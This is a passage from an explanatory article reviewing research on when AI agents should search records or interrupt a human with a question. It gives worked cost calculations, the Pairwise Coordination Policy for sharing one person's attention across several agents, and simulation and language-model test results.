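Cheap searches are still not worth repeating forever. Each failure makes it more likely that the records don't contain the answer at all. Let *r* be the probability that the answer is in the records, and *α* the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

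*q*(*k*) = *r* × *α* × (1 − *α*)<sup>*k*</sup> / (1 − *r* + *r* × (1 − *α*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

The denominator is the probability that the first *k* searches all fail, whether because the answer isn't there or because the agent overlooked it.

Now suppose an agent has sent its question, has no other work left, and finds that the person is away. Another search is worthwhile if

*q*(*k*) × (*v* + *w* / *a*) > *s*,

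where *v* is the cost of an answer, *w* the cost of one period's delay, *a* the probability that the person is available in a given period, and *s* the cost of a search. A successful search spares the person the work of answering and saves the agent an average wait of 1 / *a* periods.

In the paper's example, *r* is 0.6, and *α* and *a* are both 0.5. A successful search then saves 1 + 1 / 0.5 = 3 units.

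| Failed searches so far | Chance that the records hold the answer | Chance that the next search succeeds | Average saving from searching again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 43% | 21% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 27% | 14% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 16% | 8% | 0.24 |
| 4 | 9% | 4% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 4% | 2% | 0.07 |

A search costs 0.1, so the agent should give up after five failures and wait for the person.

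An agent that finds the answer before sending its question also avoids the notification cost, so a high notification cost makes it search longer before asking. In this example, it should ask immediately if a notification costs 1.5 units, after one failed search if it costs 3, and after three if it costs 8. At 60 units, it should ask only after six failed searches, whereas an agent that had already sent its question would stop searching sooner.

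### Good reasons to ask more often

An agent with other work to do might seem to have less need of a quick answer. Wang and colleagues show that it can be better off asking sooner. In their example for this result, a notification costs 1 unit, there is a 50% chance that the records hold the answer, and one search is enough to find out. The other costs and the person's availability are the same as before. These are the average total costs of the two ways to begin:

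| Agent's situation | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |
| One period of other work, but no searching after asking | 3.60 | 4.00 |

The 3.55 is an average of three outcomes. Half the time, the person is available at once and answers while the agent does its other work, for a total of 3 units, one each for the notification, the delay and the answer. Otherwise, the agent uses the period to search. If it finds the answer, it withdraws the question and does its other work in the next period, for a total of 3.1. If it doesn't, it works while it waits for the person, and the total averages 5.1.

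An agent with other work loses no time by waiting for the person, because it can do that work in the meantime, whereas searching for the answer would delay it. An agent with no other work might as well search, since half the time it finds the answer and doesn't need to send a question.

The last row of the table shows the effect of withdrawal. In systems that treat a question as a handover, the agent can't keep searching after it asks, so it should search first. If the agent can keep searching and withdraw the question, asking first is better, and the lowest total cost falls from 3.60 to 3.55. But the probability that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. The agent saves 0.75 in delay and 0.05 in searches, which slightly outweighs the additional 0.50 for notifications and 0.25 for answers.

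Wang and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't judge agents only by how rarely they ask. That is fair, but an advantage of 0.05 units is easily reversed. If a notification cost more than 1.1 units instead of 1, the agent with other work should search first. A designer who overlooked the time people need to find their place again after an interruption could easily underestimate the cost by more than 0.1 units.

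The effects appear beyond this example. When Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, an extra unit of other work raised the expected number of human answers in at least 88% of the settings they examined. Withdrawal lowered the total cost in every setting and raised the number of answers in 19% to 40% of them.

### Which question to answer first

When several questions are waiting, a system can score each one, perhaps by urgency, and have the person answer the highest-scoring one. Fleet-DAgger assigns people to robots in much this way. Wang and colleagues prove that, in their model, no score calculated from each task separately can always pick the right question.

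Their proof uses three tasks, which could be three supplier invoices that each lack a detail:

| Task | Cost of one period's delay | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

The bookkeeper is always available but can answer only one question per period. While the bookkeeper answers one question, the agents on the other tasks can search the records. An agent needs only one search to find out whether the records hold the answer. Each search costs 0.01, and each notification or answer costs 0.05, so delay makes up nearly all of the cost.

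Suppose only A and B are waiting. If the bookkeeper answers A first, there is a 90% chance that B's search fails and B has to wait another period, so the average delay cost is 0.9 × 1 = 0.90. If the bookkeeper answers B first, there is a 25% chance that A has to wait, so the average delay cost is 0.25 × 4 = 1.00, and the bookkeeper should therefore answer A first.

C changes this because only the bookkeeper can resolve it. If A goes first, B will probably still need the bookkeeper in the second period, and C will have to wait behind it. If B goes first, A will probably find its own answer, which leaves the bookkeeper free for C. The average total costs are:

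| Tasks waiting | Bookkeeper answers A first | Bookkeeper answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

The right order has reversed even though neither A nor B has changed, so a score based on each task alone can't give the right order in both cases. Such scores can still be useful approximations. Here the wrong choice is less than 1% worse than the right one with two tasks and about 4% worse with three.

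### The price of shared attention

A program could find the best plan by comparing every possible combination of searches, work and questions, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues instead calculate how much each pair of tasks gets in each other's way. Let *V*<sub>*i*</sub> be the lowest expected cost of task *i* when it has a person to itself, and *V*<sub>*ij*</sub> the lowest expected cost of tasks *i* and *j* when they share one person. The price of shared attention is the difference that sharing makes:

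Δ<sub>*ij*</sub> = *V*<sub>*ij*</sub> − *V*<sub>*i*</sub> − *V*<sub>*j*</sub>.

Suppose two agents, each with one task, need answers from a person who is available half the time. Each period of delay loses 4 units on one task and 1 unit on the other. The agents have no other work to do while they wait and no chance of finding the answers by searching. The person should first answer the question for the task that loses 4 units per period. The other task then waits two extra periods on average, which adds a loss of 2 units.

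Adding a third task like these, with a delay cost of 0.5, creates two more pairs at 1 unit each and brings the total for the three pairs to 4. Counting the delays directly gives the same total, because the second task waits two extra periods at 1 unit each and the third waits four at 0.5 each.

The program estimates the total cost of any situation by adding the costs of the separate tasks and the prices of all the pairs. The estimate is exact when no more than two tasks still need information, but it can be wrong when three or more do and some of the answers could still be found by searching. The Pairwise Coordination Policy (PCP) uses this estimate to choose what everyone does next. In each period, it picks the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost, then recalculates once the outcome is known. In the example with A, B and C, one answer leaves at most two open questions,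 so PCP can calculate the exact cost of answering each one first.

The price also gives an agent a reason to search on behalf of the others. Suppose a search costs 1.5 units and succeeds 24% of the time, an answer costs 0.5, a period's delay costs 1, and the person is available a quarter of the time. For a single agent with no other work, a successful search saves 0.5 + 1 / 0.25 = 4.5 units, so a search saves 1.08 on average, less than the 1.5 it costs. If a second agent is also waiting for the person and can't find its own answer, the first agent's success saves the second another 4 units of delay. The average saving rises to 2.04, so the first agent should search.

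### Simulated tasks and real language models

Wang and colleagues tested PCP on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, small enough to calculate the lowest possible cost. They compared PCP with three simple rules and with a version of PCP that ignores the price of shared attention. Under two of the rules, agents never search, and the person always has one question to answer, chosen either by delay cost or at random. Under the third, each agent finishes its other work, searches once and asks only if the search fails.

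| Policy | Average cost above the minimum | Worst case above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| PCP | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| PCP without the price | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Always ask, costliest delay first | 30.9% | 236% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138% |
| Always ask, random order | 58.8% | 331% |

PCP saved an average of 18% compared with asking about the worst delay first, 29% compared with searching once, and 31% compared with asking in random order. The version without the price did nearly as well, so most of the saving came from choosing sensibly between searching and asking for each task separately. Coordination between tasks saved only another 1.1% on average.

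Accounting for the demand on a person's attention matters more when they have many agents. In simulations, doing so saved 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48. For someone with three or four agents, making each agent search sensibly would provide most of the benefit.

In a further test, language models did the work. Each agent had to choose the cheapest of four suppliers that could deliver in time, but didn't know the latest acceptable delivery time. Its other work was to extract the current quotes from a list that also contained outdated ones, and then to work out the full cost of each. A search produced six documents, which included the real requirement only if the search succeeded. A scripted "person" gave the right answer to every question. Wang and colleagues ran each policy on ten sets of four tasks in each of four settings, with these average costs:

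| Person available | Cost of a search | PCP | PCP without the price | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| A quarter of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

PCP had the lowest average cost in every setting, though it tied with two other policies in one. The price of shared attention made the most difference when the person was rarely available and searches had a high cost. In that setting, the agents made an average of 3.6 searches and asked 3.0 questions per set with PCP, compared with no searches and 4.0 questions without the price. The average saving was 11.2%, but it varied so much between the ten sets that it could have been due to chance. The model had predicted a saving of 9.4% in this setting, which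 is better evidence that the saving is real.

The language models chose the right supplier all 640 times and always recognised whether a search had succeeded. The test therefore shows that the policy can run with real agents on easy documents, but it adds little to the simulations. The policy decided when to ask, rather than the models. This is probably wise, since the vision-language models in Pathak and Krishna's experiment hardly changed how often they asked when the cost of a question quadrupled.

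### Wrong answers, tired people and unknown probabilities

In the model, the person's answers are always right. A small error rate could change which action is better in some cases. In the example with one period of other work, asking first is better by 0.05 units but makes the person 25 percentage points more likely to have to answer. If 2% of the person's answers were wrong and every successful search were right, asking first would lose its advantage once a wrong answer caused a loss of more than 10 units, the equivalent of ten periods of delay. Searches can also return wrong information, such as an outdated delivery time, which would favour asking.

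PCP also assumes that the person never tires. Its price for shared attention includes the time other agents spend waiting, but not any loss of care in the answers they get. If people behave at all like Turan's simulated reviewer, the price should also include each question's effect on the reliability of later answers, and PCP asks too often. Reliability may decline less for questions like these than for permission prompts, because a person can't specify a time zone just by clicking "approve". But many agents suggest an answer along with the question, and a tired person can accept it without thinking.

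PCP also requires estimates of how likely a search is to succeed and how often the person is available. Wang and colleagues gave it wrong estimates in 144 of the simulated sets. Its average cost rose from 0.10% above the minimum to at most 0.74%, but the worst case rose from 1.8% to 10.3%. The largest errors came when the estimate of the person's availability was too low, and in those cases the version without the price did better on average.

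Real availability is also less random than in the model. A person who has just answered one question is probably still at the desk and could answer four more, while a person in a meeting may be away for an hour, so agents should have their questions ready for the start of a session. Five questions in one session might interrupt the person only once, but the model counts each notification as a separate interruption.

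An agent in the model can't act on a guess. In practice, the agent building the sales report could assume the head office's time zone, state the assumption in the report, and correct it if the person objects. When a mistake is this easy to undo, guessing may take less total effort than searching or asking.

The policy also depends on knowing how much a delay would matter for each task, and the tests with wrong inputs didn't include errors in these values. At Anthropic, agents ask for trivial and urgent help in the same tone, so a program can't determine from the requests alone how much a delay would matter. Someone would have to supply this information for each task or correct the program's estimates, which would take some of the attention the policy is meant to save.
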